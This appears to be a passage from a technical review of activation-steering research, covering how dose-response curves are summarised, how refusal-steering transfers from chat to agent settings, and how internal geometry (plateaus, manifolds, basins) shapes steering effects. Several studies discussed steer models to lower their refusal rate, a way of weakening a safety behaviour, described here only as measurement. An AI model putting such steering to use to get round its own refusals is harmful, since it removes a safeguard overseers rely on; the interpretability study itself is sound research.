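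Longer outputs distort the curve further. The judge that Taimeskhanov and colleagues first used marked a text as positive if it contained any word linked to the concept. If each word in a 20-word text independently has a 1 per cent chance of being such a word, the judge marks 18 per cent of texts as positive. That share rises to 64 per cent at 5 per cent per word and 88 per cent at 10 per cent per word. Measured behaviour would therefore appear to level off while the model's own probabilities were still near the bottom of their S-shaped curve.

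The same permissive rule helps explain why these curves stay high where Bas and Novak's trait scores fall. At α = 200, the most probable tokens under joy steering included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". A string of such words passes a test for the presence of joy, but it expresses a joyful character poorly and doesn't answer a question.

Changing the answer format can even remove the effect of the steering's sign. Raj chose layers and coefficients by the probability a model gives to one of two prepared answers, while limiting the loss on three general benchmarks. On a new set of two-choice questions, the vector for hallucination (made-up or unsupported claims) moved this probability in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions. Raj then had the models write free answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and another language model scored them from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.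 Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering | Half the difference between the signs | Average of the signs minus no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

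The last two columns, calculated from Raj's averages, separate the part of the effect that reverses with the sign of α from the part that does not. Most of the sycophancy effect reverses, but none of the hallucination effect does, and steering in either direction makes the model fabricate slightly more. General damage to the model would produce this hallucination result, because a disturbed model is likely to make more things up. The separation is approximate, since Raj chose the strengths for the two signs separately and did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

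### What a plateau or reversal can say about the component

A steering curve can't show how large the steered component's own output can get. The researcher adds the vector after the component has produced its output, so whatever normally limits that output doesn't limit the steered value. If a neuron never exceeds an activation of 5 on ordinary text, steering can still set it to 50, and the curve shows how the rest of the model responds to that value.

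The cause of a plateau therefore lies after the point of intervention, and comparing readouts can help locate it. If a probability levels off while the logit difference keeps climbing, the softmax is causing the plateau. If the logit difference also levels off, the researcher can compare it with the curve that normalisation alone would produce, as in the example with lengths 100 and 10. If it flattens while αv is still small relative to the stream, the cause is probably in the later layers, such as an attention head that already gives all its attention to one position.

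Reversals need similar checks, because a measure can fall without the component having started to work against the behaviour. A single token's probability can fall because a related token has overtaken it, and a trait score can fall because the text has broken down. Stronger evidence of opposition would be a logit difference that falls as α increases while the output is still coherent and the added vector is small. Even then, the opposition would come from later components that respond to the change. It would also have to grow faster than the direct effect of the steering, because opposition that grows in strict proportion to that effect makes the curve less steep but can't reverse it.

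A flat curve can also mislead, because the sweep may have stopped too early. In *Look Before You Steer*, coefficients that were too strong for a late layer of a 2-billion-parameter model were too weak for a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. Most features tested in the larger model needed coefficients beyond the end of the range, and would have appeared to have no effect on the output in a shorter sweep.

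## Summarising a behavioural curve by slope, midpoint and ceiling

A steering sweep gives a readout for every coefficient, but papers usually reduce the curve to one or two numbers to compare behaviours, components or models. Some report the slope of a straight line through the points, while others fit an S-shaped curve and report its midpoint and ceiling. These numbers measure different properties of the response, so the ranking of two components can depend on which number is used.

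### The steerability slope

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, summarised each vector's effect by its "steerability". At coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, they measured the average logit difference, over the test prompts, between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Steerability is the slope of the least-squares line through these averages.

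Braun applied this measure to 36 sets of two-choice questions in Llama 2-7B-Chat. In one set, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. He kept the vectors at their raw length, so a slope of 2 means that adding the average contrast once raises the logit difference by about 2.

Because the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the slope has a short formula:

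S = Σ α m(α) / Σ α² = (1/7) Σ α m(α)

where m(α) is the average logit difference at coefficient α. This works out as a weighted average of three simpler slopes. The slope between −1.5 and 1.5 has a weight of 64 per cent, the slope between −1 and 1 has 29 per cent, and the slope between −0.5 and 0.5 has 7 per cent. The two outermost points therefore dominate, and the unsteered value m(0) has no weight at all.

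Any change that is equal for both signs of α also cancels out of the slope. If steering in either direction raised the readout by 3, the slope would be zero despite the large effect. Raj's hallucination vector showed this pattern in free text.

A slope describes the curve well when the response is nearly linear, as a logit difference often is over a narrow range of steering strengths. Once the curve levels off, the fitted slope depends on how wide a range was tested.

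### Potency and efficacy

A four-parameter logistic curve can describe a response that levels off. One common form, for α of zero or more, is

R(α) = floor + (ceiling − floor) × αᵏ / (mᵏ + αᵏ)

The floor is the response without steering, and the ceiling is the level that the response approaches at large coefficients. The midpoint m is the coefficient α at which the response is halfway from floor to ceiling. The exponent k sets the steepness. Raising the response from 10 to 90 per cent of the full effect requires an 81-fold increase in α if k = 1, a ninefold increase if k = 2 and a threefold increase if k = 4.

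Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency (how little of it is needed) from its efficacy (how much it can achieve). For a steering vector, a low midpoint means high potency, and a large gap between floor and ceiling means high efficacy. For example, if vectors A and B both have a floor of 0 and a steepness of 2, but A has a ceiling of 0.4 and a midpoint of 2 while B has a ceiling of 0.9 and a midpoint of 6, then A is more potent and B has higher efficacy.

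| α | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Effect of B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Effect of B ÷ effect of A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

A has the larger effect up to about α = 4.6, and B has the larger effect above that. A researcher who tested both vectors only at α = 2 would conclude that A matters about twice as much as B, but testing only at α = 16 would lead to the opposite conclusion. Average slopes also depend on the range tested. A's average slope is more than twice B's between α = 0 and 2, but only half of B's between 0 and 16.

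The midpoint is relative to each curve's own ceiling. A reaches its midpoint at an effect of 0.20 and B at 0.45, so their midpoints are coefficients for different effects. *Look Before You Steer* avoids this by recording the smallest tested coefficient that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. That coefficient depends on both potency and efficacy. A would need a coefficient of 1.2 for a 10-point rise, and B would need 2.1. A 50-point rise would need a coefficient of 6.7 for B and would be impossible for A.

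Some features don't reach the threshold within the tested range, and leaving them out lowers the average coefficient. At layer 36 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 46 of 100 features did not reach it. The other 54 needed an average coefficient of 4.83, but the average for all 100 would be higher because the missing values are all above 20.

### Steering in chat and in an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared a model's response to steering in two settings. In the chat setting, the model answered a single message. In the agent setting, it received the same message inside a ReAct scaffold, a format in which the model reasons, calls tools and reads their results over several turns. The tools were dummies with fixed outputs. Each comparison used 200 prompts and the same vector at the same layer, with steering intended to either raise or lower the model's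 refusal rate.

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, divided the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat at a single operating point. The ratios ran from 0.43 to 2.00, and the paper described models at the two ends as amplifiers and attenuators. The revised version, which covers eight cases in six models, sweeps the coefficient in both settings and fits a logistic curve to each.

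| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Shift (95% interval) | Range of effect ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raise refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, lower refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lower refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raise refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 0.84 to 10.05 |
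| Qwen2.5-3B, raise refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, raise refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | not scored |
| OLMo-2-7B, raise refusal | 16.7 | 37.1 | +20.4, rejected | not scored |
| Starling-7B, lower refusal | 7.3 | 6.9 | −0.4, rejected | not scored |

Pinto rejected the last two cases because at least one midpoint was at or above the coefficient at which the steering vector no longer separates the two settings better than random vectors do. Gemma was added to the study after Pinto had fixed the set of cases for the ratio analysis.

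In all five scored cases, the effect ratio is above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others, so whether a model counts as an amplifier or an attenuator depends on the coefficient. In four of the five cases, though, either the values above 1 or the values below 1 all stay within 17 per cent of it.

A single ratio can also hide opposite shifts in the midpoint. The agent setting raised Llama's midpoint by 21 per cent and lowered the midpoint of Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, by 37 per cent. Yet Llama's ratio at a coefficient of 9 is 1.00 and Qwen's at a coefficient of 53 is 1.04, with overlapping intervals. Both coefficients are well past the midpoints, where the curves have nearly levelled off, so the ratio is close to 1 whichever way the midpoint moved.

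Pinto does not apply this criticism to the slopes of Tan and colleagues, who tried several ranges of coefficients and found the same broad pattern in each.

The fitted ceilings in the two settings agree to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but as Pinto points out, this doesn't show that steering is equally effective in both. When steering lowers refusal, the "ceiling" is the refusal rate at the end of the curve. If refusal starts at 0.9 in one setting and 0.6 in the other, and steering brings both to 0, the ceilings are identical but the first drop is 1.5 times as large as the second. A rate also can't go above 1 or below 0, so two curves that reach the same limit will have the same ceiling even if one vector could have had a larger effect.

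If the curves differed only in their midpoints, the effect ratio would stay on one side of 1. The fits confirm that they differ in some other way too, because in three of the five cases the shift at 25 per cent of the response is reliably different from the shift at 75 per cent. Moving the midpoint still fits the data better than stretching the curve vertically in all five cases, or in four if the fit leaves out the highest coefficients.

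The direction of the shifts is better established than their size. The direction stayed the same across five families of S-shaped curve, but the estimated size varied by up to a factor of three. The logistic curve fit best in only one of the five cases.

Raw shifts also can't be compared across models. Gemma's shift of −886 is about 70 times as large as Qwen's −12.4, but they lower the chat midpoints by 38 and 37 per cent respectively. Dividing the coefficients by the length of the residual stream, as other papers do, reduced the spread of the chat midpoints in the six accepted cases from 479-fold to 22-fold. That spread is still too wide to treat coefficients in different models as equivalent.

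### How a reversal produced a false shift

The largest upward shift in the table, +20.4 for OLMo-2-7B, is an artefact of the fit. In the agent setting, the response rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30, then fell to about zero at 43. Pinto calculated these values from coherent answers only, which made up about 23 per cent of the answers at 30 and only two of the 200 at 43.

A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, and the best fit here was a descending curve from 0.73 to 0 with a midpoint of 37.1. This midpoint marks the collapse, not the rise in refusal that the vector was supposed to cause. Subtracting the chat midpoint of 16.7 from it gives +20.4.

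The weighting made the problem worse. The fit gives more weight to points with less uncertainty, but two answers were too few to calculate the uncertainty at 43. The code replaced the missing uncertainty with the smallest value it allowed, so one of the least reliable points received the greatest weight. In chat, no coherent answers remained at 43, so that curve lacked the point and the two fits covered different ranges.

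Without a fitted curve, the coefficients at which the measured responses cross 0.5 give a shift of −3.6. Pinto concludes that the data can't identify a shift in this case and does not treat −3.6 as the corrected value. The fitted and directly measured shifts have opposite signs in both rejected cases and in none of the six accepted ones. Comparing the signs therefore gives a useful warning, but eight cases are too few to estimate how reliable it is.

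### Limits of the chat-to-agent study

Once the OLMo case is rejected, the only upward shift is in Llama. The interval for that shift includes zero (−0.03 to 1.59) if the fit excludes coefficients at which the vector no longer does better than random vectors. The study was also more likely to miss upward shifts than downward ones, so one positive case is weak evidence of how common upward shifts are.

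The settings differ in their prompts as well as in the scaffold. The chat system prompt includes an instruction to comply, which the agent prompt lacks. The agent prompt is also longer, so the vector acts at more token positions. Pinto matched the positions and found that the shift kept its sign and that the extra positions accounted for less than half of its size.

A change in the length of the residual stream alone can't explain the results. The stream was 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the agent setting in all five cases tested. A given steering coefficient is therefore a larger push relative to the stream, which should lower every midpoint, but Llama's midpoint rose.

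Pinto also tried to predict the shifts from measurements taken before the models generated any steered text. The predictor ranked the first four models perfectly, and still did so when a fifth was added. Pinto then registered a forecast that Gemma's shift would be positive and, after correcting for scale, the largest of six. The shift was negative, and Pinto reports the predictor as refuted. The perfect ranking of four models was weak evidence anyway, since a random ranking would be correct one time in 24.

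An automated AI system designed, ran and scored the study's experiments. The one human author set the study's direction and reviewed the system's output. The paper is unusually open about its errors, but its findings would be considerably more convincing if someone independently repeated even one or two cases.

### A smooth average of abrupt responses

Suppose each of 100 prompts switches from compliance to refusal at its own threshold value of α. Six have thresholds below 2.5, 44 between 2.5 and 5, 44 between 5 and 10, and six above 10. The refusal rate is 0.06 at α = 2.5, 0.50 at α = 5 and 0.94 at α = 10. These values lie on a smooth logistic curve with a midpoint of 5 and a steepness of 4, although no prompt responds gradually.

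In this example, the average curve shows the share of prompts whose threshold is at or below α, so its parameters describe the set of prompts. The midpoint is the median threshold, and the steepness shows how closely the thresholds cluster. If every prompt switched at α = 5, the curve would be a vertical step. If some prompts never switched, the ceiling would be the share that did. A gentle slope may therefore mean that the prompts have different thresholds rather than that the component acts gradually on each prompt.

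The logits behind an abrupt switch may still change smoothly. Suppose that refusal starts b logits behind compliance on a prompt, and that steering closes the gap by c logits per unit of α. A model that always picks the more probable option switches at

α = b / c

With c = 1, prompts that start 5 and 10 logits behind switch at steering strengths of 5 and 10. If a new setting reduces every starting gap by 2, every threshold falls by 2, and so does the midpoint. The vector's effect on the logits hasn't changed, although the lower midpoint makes it appear more potent. Pinto acknowledges that a fitted midpoint reflects the model's starting position as well as its response to steering.

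Averages can also hide prompts that respond in opposite directions. If the logit difference rises by 1 per unit of α on 80 prompts and falls by 1.5 on the other 20, the average slope is 0.5. A vector that raised the logit difference by 0.5 per unit on every prompt would have the same steerability.

### Which vectors have unreliable slopes

Because of such cases, Braun reports the share of prompts for which adding the vector at α = 1 lowers the logit difference it should raise. This share is smaller, and the slope is steeper, for behaviours with high directional agreement, which is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

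A second predictor is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. Braun measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

The means and variances describe the two groups' positions along the vector. A d′ of 2 means the group averages are two typical standard deviations apart. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with a higher d′.

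Some of the link between agreement and slope may follow from how researchers build the vectors. If d is the activation difference for one pair and θ is its angle to the steering vector v, then

‖v‖ = average of ‖d‖ cos θ

Suppose every difference has length 10. An average cosine of 0.8 gives a steering vector of length 8, while an average cosine of 0.4 gives one of length 4. At α = 1 the vector added for the first behaviour is twice as long, so its slope would be twice as steep even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions. Braun also finds that the individual differences are longer for the more steerable behaviours, which would widen the gap between the slopes. The share of prompts that move the wrong way is better evidence, because if a prompt's response is close to linear, lengthening the vector doesn't change which way it moves.

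Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. Its correlation with the steerability slope was 0.76, so it accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in slope. The correlation was 0.74 when they controlled for differences between datasets or, separately, between layers. Directional agreement predicted the slope nearly as well.

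To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the feature's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the average difference recovered that direction. A shallow slope in a real model may therefore mean that the researcher's vector missed the direction the model uses, not that the direction is unimportant. They note that their evidence is correlational, so something else could cause both the separation and the steep slopes.

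These predictors work for whole behaviours but may not identify which prompts will fail. Pinto cites a test by Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, in which the similarity of activation differences had almost no correlation (−0.034) with how individual samples responded.

*Look Before You Steer* looks for predictors of potency in the weights of sparse autoencoders. Features whose directions lie close to many others tended to reach the 10-point threshold at smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between this crowding and the coefficient needed was −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and −0.55 at the same layer of the 9-billion-parameter one. Crowding helped to rank the features but explained almost none of the variation in the coefficients. The paper suggests that steering along one feature also pushes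 its neighbours. If so, a low threshold may reflect the combined effect of several features, which would make it weaker evidence of what the steered feature does alone.

### Checks for a fitted curve

Estimating a midpoint requires measurements on both sides of it, preferably with some close to it. Pinto requires at least five coefficients in each setting, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the fitted midpoint between them. In the data collected for the paper's first version, only one of the 25 combinations of model, aim and layer with sweeps in both settings met this rule. In one that failed, Llama's refusal rate was 0.72 at a coefficient of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. The midpoint could be almost anywhere between 4 and 8, and more measurements above 8 would not help to find it.

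The same sweep should also be run with random vectors of matching length. Pinto used at least five in each case to screen the results, but did not subtract their effect before fitting the curves. Subtracting their average effect changed the shift from −5.5 to −8.3 for OLMo-2-7B steered away from refusal. The conclusions stayed the same in only five of the eight cases, so the correction is worth reporting even where it isn't part of the main fit.

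Curves for individual prompts show whether the average hides thresholds or responses in the wrong direction. They should use logit differences where possible, because a yes-or-no readout can make every curve look abrupt.

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to draw prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refit the curve using each drawn prompt's results at every coefficient. After thousands of refits, the middle 95 per cent of the midpoints forms the interval. This interval shows how much the midpoint depends on the choice of prompts, but not whether the curve has the right shape. The false shift of +20.4 had an interval of only 18.9 to 21.8.

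Coherence should be plotted as a separate curve alongside the effect, because discarding incoherent answers changes which prompts the effect is measured on. In the OLMo case, the refusal rate at a coefficient of 30 was nearly 1 with incoherent answers discarded, but would have been about 0.23 if they had been counted as non-refusals.

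## Reading changes in internal geometry against dose

A behavioural curve records only the end of the computation, so it can't show which layer produces a threshold or a plateau. Researchers can look for the source by recording activations during the same sweep and plotting how they move as the dose grows. They have at least five measurements to choose from:

- **Projection on a direction** is how far the activation extends along it, h·u for a direction u of length one.
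- **Angle** is how far the activation has turned from its unsteered position, whatever its length.
- **Length** is the size of the activation, ‖h‖.
- **Distance to a class centre** is how far the activation lies from the average for one kind of prompt, such as requests the model refuses.
- **Overlap of principal subspaces** compares whole sets of activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set varies most. If u₁ to u_k are the top k directions without steering and w₁ to w_k are the top k with it, the overlap is (1/k) Σ (uᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over all pairs. It is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are at right angles.

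### What the arithmetic fixes in advance

At the layer where the researcher adds αv, the projection on v rises by α‖v‖ whatever the model does. An untrained network would give the same straight line. Arithmetic fixes the other measurements at that layer too, but their curves can bend. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the push is at right angles to it:

| Size of the push | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
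|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the push direction | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Angle from the original | 0° | 27° | 45° | 63° | 76° |
| Length | 10 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| Distance to a class centre reached by a push of 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The tangent of the angle is the push divided by the original length, so the first push of 10 turns the activation by 45 degrees, but a second push of 10 adds only 18. The angle curve flattens, and the distance to the class centre falls and then rises, because of the geometry of the push. Neither shape gives any information about the model, such as whether it counteracts the push or begins to respond differently.

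The angle is still worth plotting because normalisation makes later layers respond more to the stream's direction than to its length. A behavioural curve that flattens as α increases may be nearly straight when plotted against the angle.

Subspace overlap can also mislead by staying at 1 when steering or a full swap completely changes the output. Adding the same αv to every activation shifts the whole set without changing the differences between activations, so the overlap at that layer stays at 1 at every dose, provided the analysis subtracts the mean first, as PCA normally does. A full swap applied to both members of every pair also gives an overlap of 1, because the set still contains the same activations.

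Later layers are more informative, but part of what they show is still arithmetic. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, so the projection on v at a later layer is

projection = unsteered projection + α‖v‖ + response of the layers in between

If a push of 10 along v raises the projection by 7 a few layers later, the layers in between have written −3 along v, opposing the push. If the projection rises by 14, they have added 4. The raw projection increases in both cases, but subtracting the push, α‖v‖, distinguishes the two. If the researcher steers only one token position, there is nothing to subtract at later positions, because any change there must have come through attention.

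### Separating angle from length

Steering by addition changes both the angle and the length of an activation. To find out which matters, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* first trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. In seven models, probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. The information about these concepts is therefore in the activation's direction.

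Length could still affect what the model does with that information. The paper tested this by fixing the angle and varying the length:

y = βr(γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here r is the activation's original length, u is the unit vector in the steering direction, and w is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to u. The cosine between the steered activation and u is γ, and β multiplies the length. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered task changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

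Addition lengthens the activation. If the activation starts at right angles to u, adding enough of u to reach a cosine of γ multiplies its length by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. This fits the paper's finding that, at high γ, addition tuned to reach the same angle on every token damaged the model's predictions less than rotation at constant length.

The paper suggests that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because the next layer receives the same normalised vector at β = 1 and β = 1.2. A longer stream does reduce the relative weight of what later layers add to it, so the benefit may come from weakening their response. The evidence that length helps is also mixed. In the experiments that added one fixed vector to all tokens, restoring the original length afterwards made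 little difference, even though that comparison also changes only the length. All the experiments steered at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through each model.

### Straight paths and curved ones

Partial swaps and steering both move an activation along a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), compares straight lines with curves that follow the model's own activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar tasks about months, letters and ages. They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the network, as well as the probability of each possible answer and the combined probability of all other tokens.

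From these they fitted two curves, which they call manifolds:

1. For the activation manifold, they reduced the activations to their 64 main principal components and averaged all prompts with the same answer, which gives seven points for the weekdays. They then drew a smooth curve through the points, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.
2. For the behaviour manifold, they averaged the output probabilities for each answer, took square roots and fitted a second curve through the results. After this step, ordinary distance is proportional to the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖/√2, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

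They then measured the distance between pairs of points in activation space, both along the curve and in a straight line, and correlated each distance with distance along the behaviour manifold. The last two columns of the table come from the steering experiment described below.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Departure from natural outputs, curved path | Departure, straight path |
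|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are not very surprising, because distances along two curves almost have to match if the curves visit the same points in the same order with fairly even spacing. The low correlations for straight-line distance are more informative, because they show that the activation curves bend enough to make straight-line distance a poor guide to differences in output.

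To test whether the curve matters to the model, which correlations can't show, Wurgaft and colleagues also steered along both paths. For each pair of answers, they moved the activation from one answer's average to the other's in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path, probability passed through neighbouring answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer. The departure columns give the outputs' total distance from the behaviour manifold, summed over the 50 steps. On average, this total was 2.8 times as large for the straight path as for the curved one.

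A perfect circle shows why the path matters. Put the seven days at equal intervals around it and suppose that the model names whichever day is nearest. Moving from Monday to Thursday then gives:

| Day named | Dose range on the straight path | Dose range around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 to 0.36 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Tuesday | 0.36 to 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Wednesday | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
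| Thursday | 0.64 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |

On the straight path, Tuesday and Wednesday together occupy only the middle 28 per cent of the doses. The path also passes close to the centre of the circle, where all seven days are about equally far away, so a small irregularity could make the model skip a day. The threshold for "Thursday" is 0.64 on the straight path and 0.83 on the other, although the model and both endpoints are the same. A dose-response curve therefore depends on the path as well as the component, and a researcher who reports a threshold or midpoint has to say which path produced it.

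Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose outputs along the behaviour manifold and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce them. The paths they found bent towards the activation manifold and matched it with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For three of the tasks, the search included a small penalty on unusual lengths, which would itself discourage a shortcut through the middle. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached an R² of 0.77.

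The 2.8-fold advantage is hard to interpret because the steering experiment replaced more of the activation on the straight path than on the curved one. The researchers overwrote the entire activation on the straight path, but only the 64 principal components on the curved path, keeping the rest of the prompt's own activation. Losing the rest may have caused some of the straight path's unnatural outputs. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would show whether it did. Both paths also start from an activation averaged over prompts, so their first step, unlike a dose of 0, does not leave the model unchanged.

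The results extend to two dimensions. When the model learned from its prompt that a set of nouns formed a 5 × 5 grid, the correlations were 0.99 along the fitted surface and 0.90 along a straight line. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.06, but the "behaviour" was calculated from the same activations, so part of the agreement is built in. In all the language tasks, the answer is a single token that names the position on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable shape.

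### Plateaus around natural activations

The path also determines how soon anything happens. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations of two prompts at the last token after the first layer and interpolated between them at 50 doses. At each dose they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved:

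d(s) = ‖F(A) − F(A + s(B − A))‖

A and B are the two early activations, and F is all the layers that follow. When the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", d(s) stayed almost flat, jumped near the middle and went flat again. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. When the prompts were identical except that one ended in "mist" and the other in "dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

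These flat stretches are called activation plateaus. They come from training, since networks with random weights gave nearly straight curves and the jump became steeper as training went on. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was also steeper in larger models. Interpolating after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

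On a plateau, attribution patching would give an estimate near zero even for a swap that changes the answer. The jump may come from mixing two distinct items, like the two landmarks in the earlier example, because the activation at the last position after one layer probably still represents little more than the last word.

Some directions leave the plateau sooner than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, removed length from the comparison by rotating the activation a towards a direction d:

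a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the displacement at the second-to-last layer. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared random directions with two contrastive ones, average differences between prompts about wealth and poverty and between prompts about men and women. At every angle, the contrastive directions produced a larger displacement than the random baseline on at least 63 per cent of the test inputs. The median difference was reliably above zero, but many individual inputs went the other way.

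Their main test compares single directions with mixtures. They define the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest angle at which the displacement passes a threshold, set at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. They then assume that the response to a push with parts x₁ and x₂ along two directions depends on

w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

where w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to each direction. If p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same angle as either one alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further, which suggests that the model treats the individual directions as special.

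The exponent p was about 2.3 for contrastive directions across six models, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect this to superposition, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions and so must suppress interference between them. With p = 2, the model could not single out more directions than it has dimensions. In a toy model with known features, p exceeded 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions rotated away from those.

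The effect is small, though. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5 per cent larger than either direction alone. The result supports the idea that contrastive directions are closer than random ones to something the model uses, but the angle at which the plateau breaks on a single prompt couldn't reliably identify a feature.

### Basins and the choice of steering strength

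In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) plotted how fast the output of a group of layers moves as the input moves around a circle. This speed is the slope of the geometric response. The layers bring neighbouring activations closer together relative to the surroundings where the speed is low, and spread them apart where it is high. A plateau followed by a jump in the response therefore appears as low speed followed by a peak.

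In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from real text lay in low-speed regions, which the researchers call basins. On a circle through two such activations, a peak in speed usually separated them. Synthetic activations with the same average and spread as the real ones generally shared one basin. The height of the peak alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. The difference appeared only over several layers together. Some of these experiments removed nearly all the surrounding text, which left little context for attention to use.

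If each basin corresponds to a kind of output, steering should work when it moves an activation from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers steered only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusal. The model refused, and its later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. This single example shows that steering one token can affect later ones, which a curve measured at the first token would not capture.

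In a larger test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They compared one fixed strength for all tokens with a strength chosen for each token to place its activation at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. They tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia and tested both methods on 10,000 Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 from other web text. The table gives the percentages of next tokens that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

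| Choice of strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, not Chinese | Other web text, Chinese | Other web text, not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at its raw length | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One tuned strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Set by the basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Using the basins gave better results than the tuned strength in every column. For the share of Chinese tokens, it closed the gap to the best possible result by about 9 per cent on Wikipedia and 41 per cent on other text. The position of the basin therefore partly indicates the dose a token needs. The comparison does not include a method that turns every activation by the same angle, which would show how much of the gain comes from the basins and how much from adjusting the strength for each token.

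### Strong geometry with a weak causal effect

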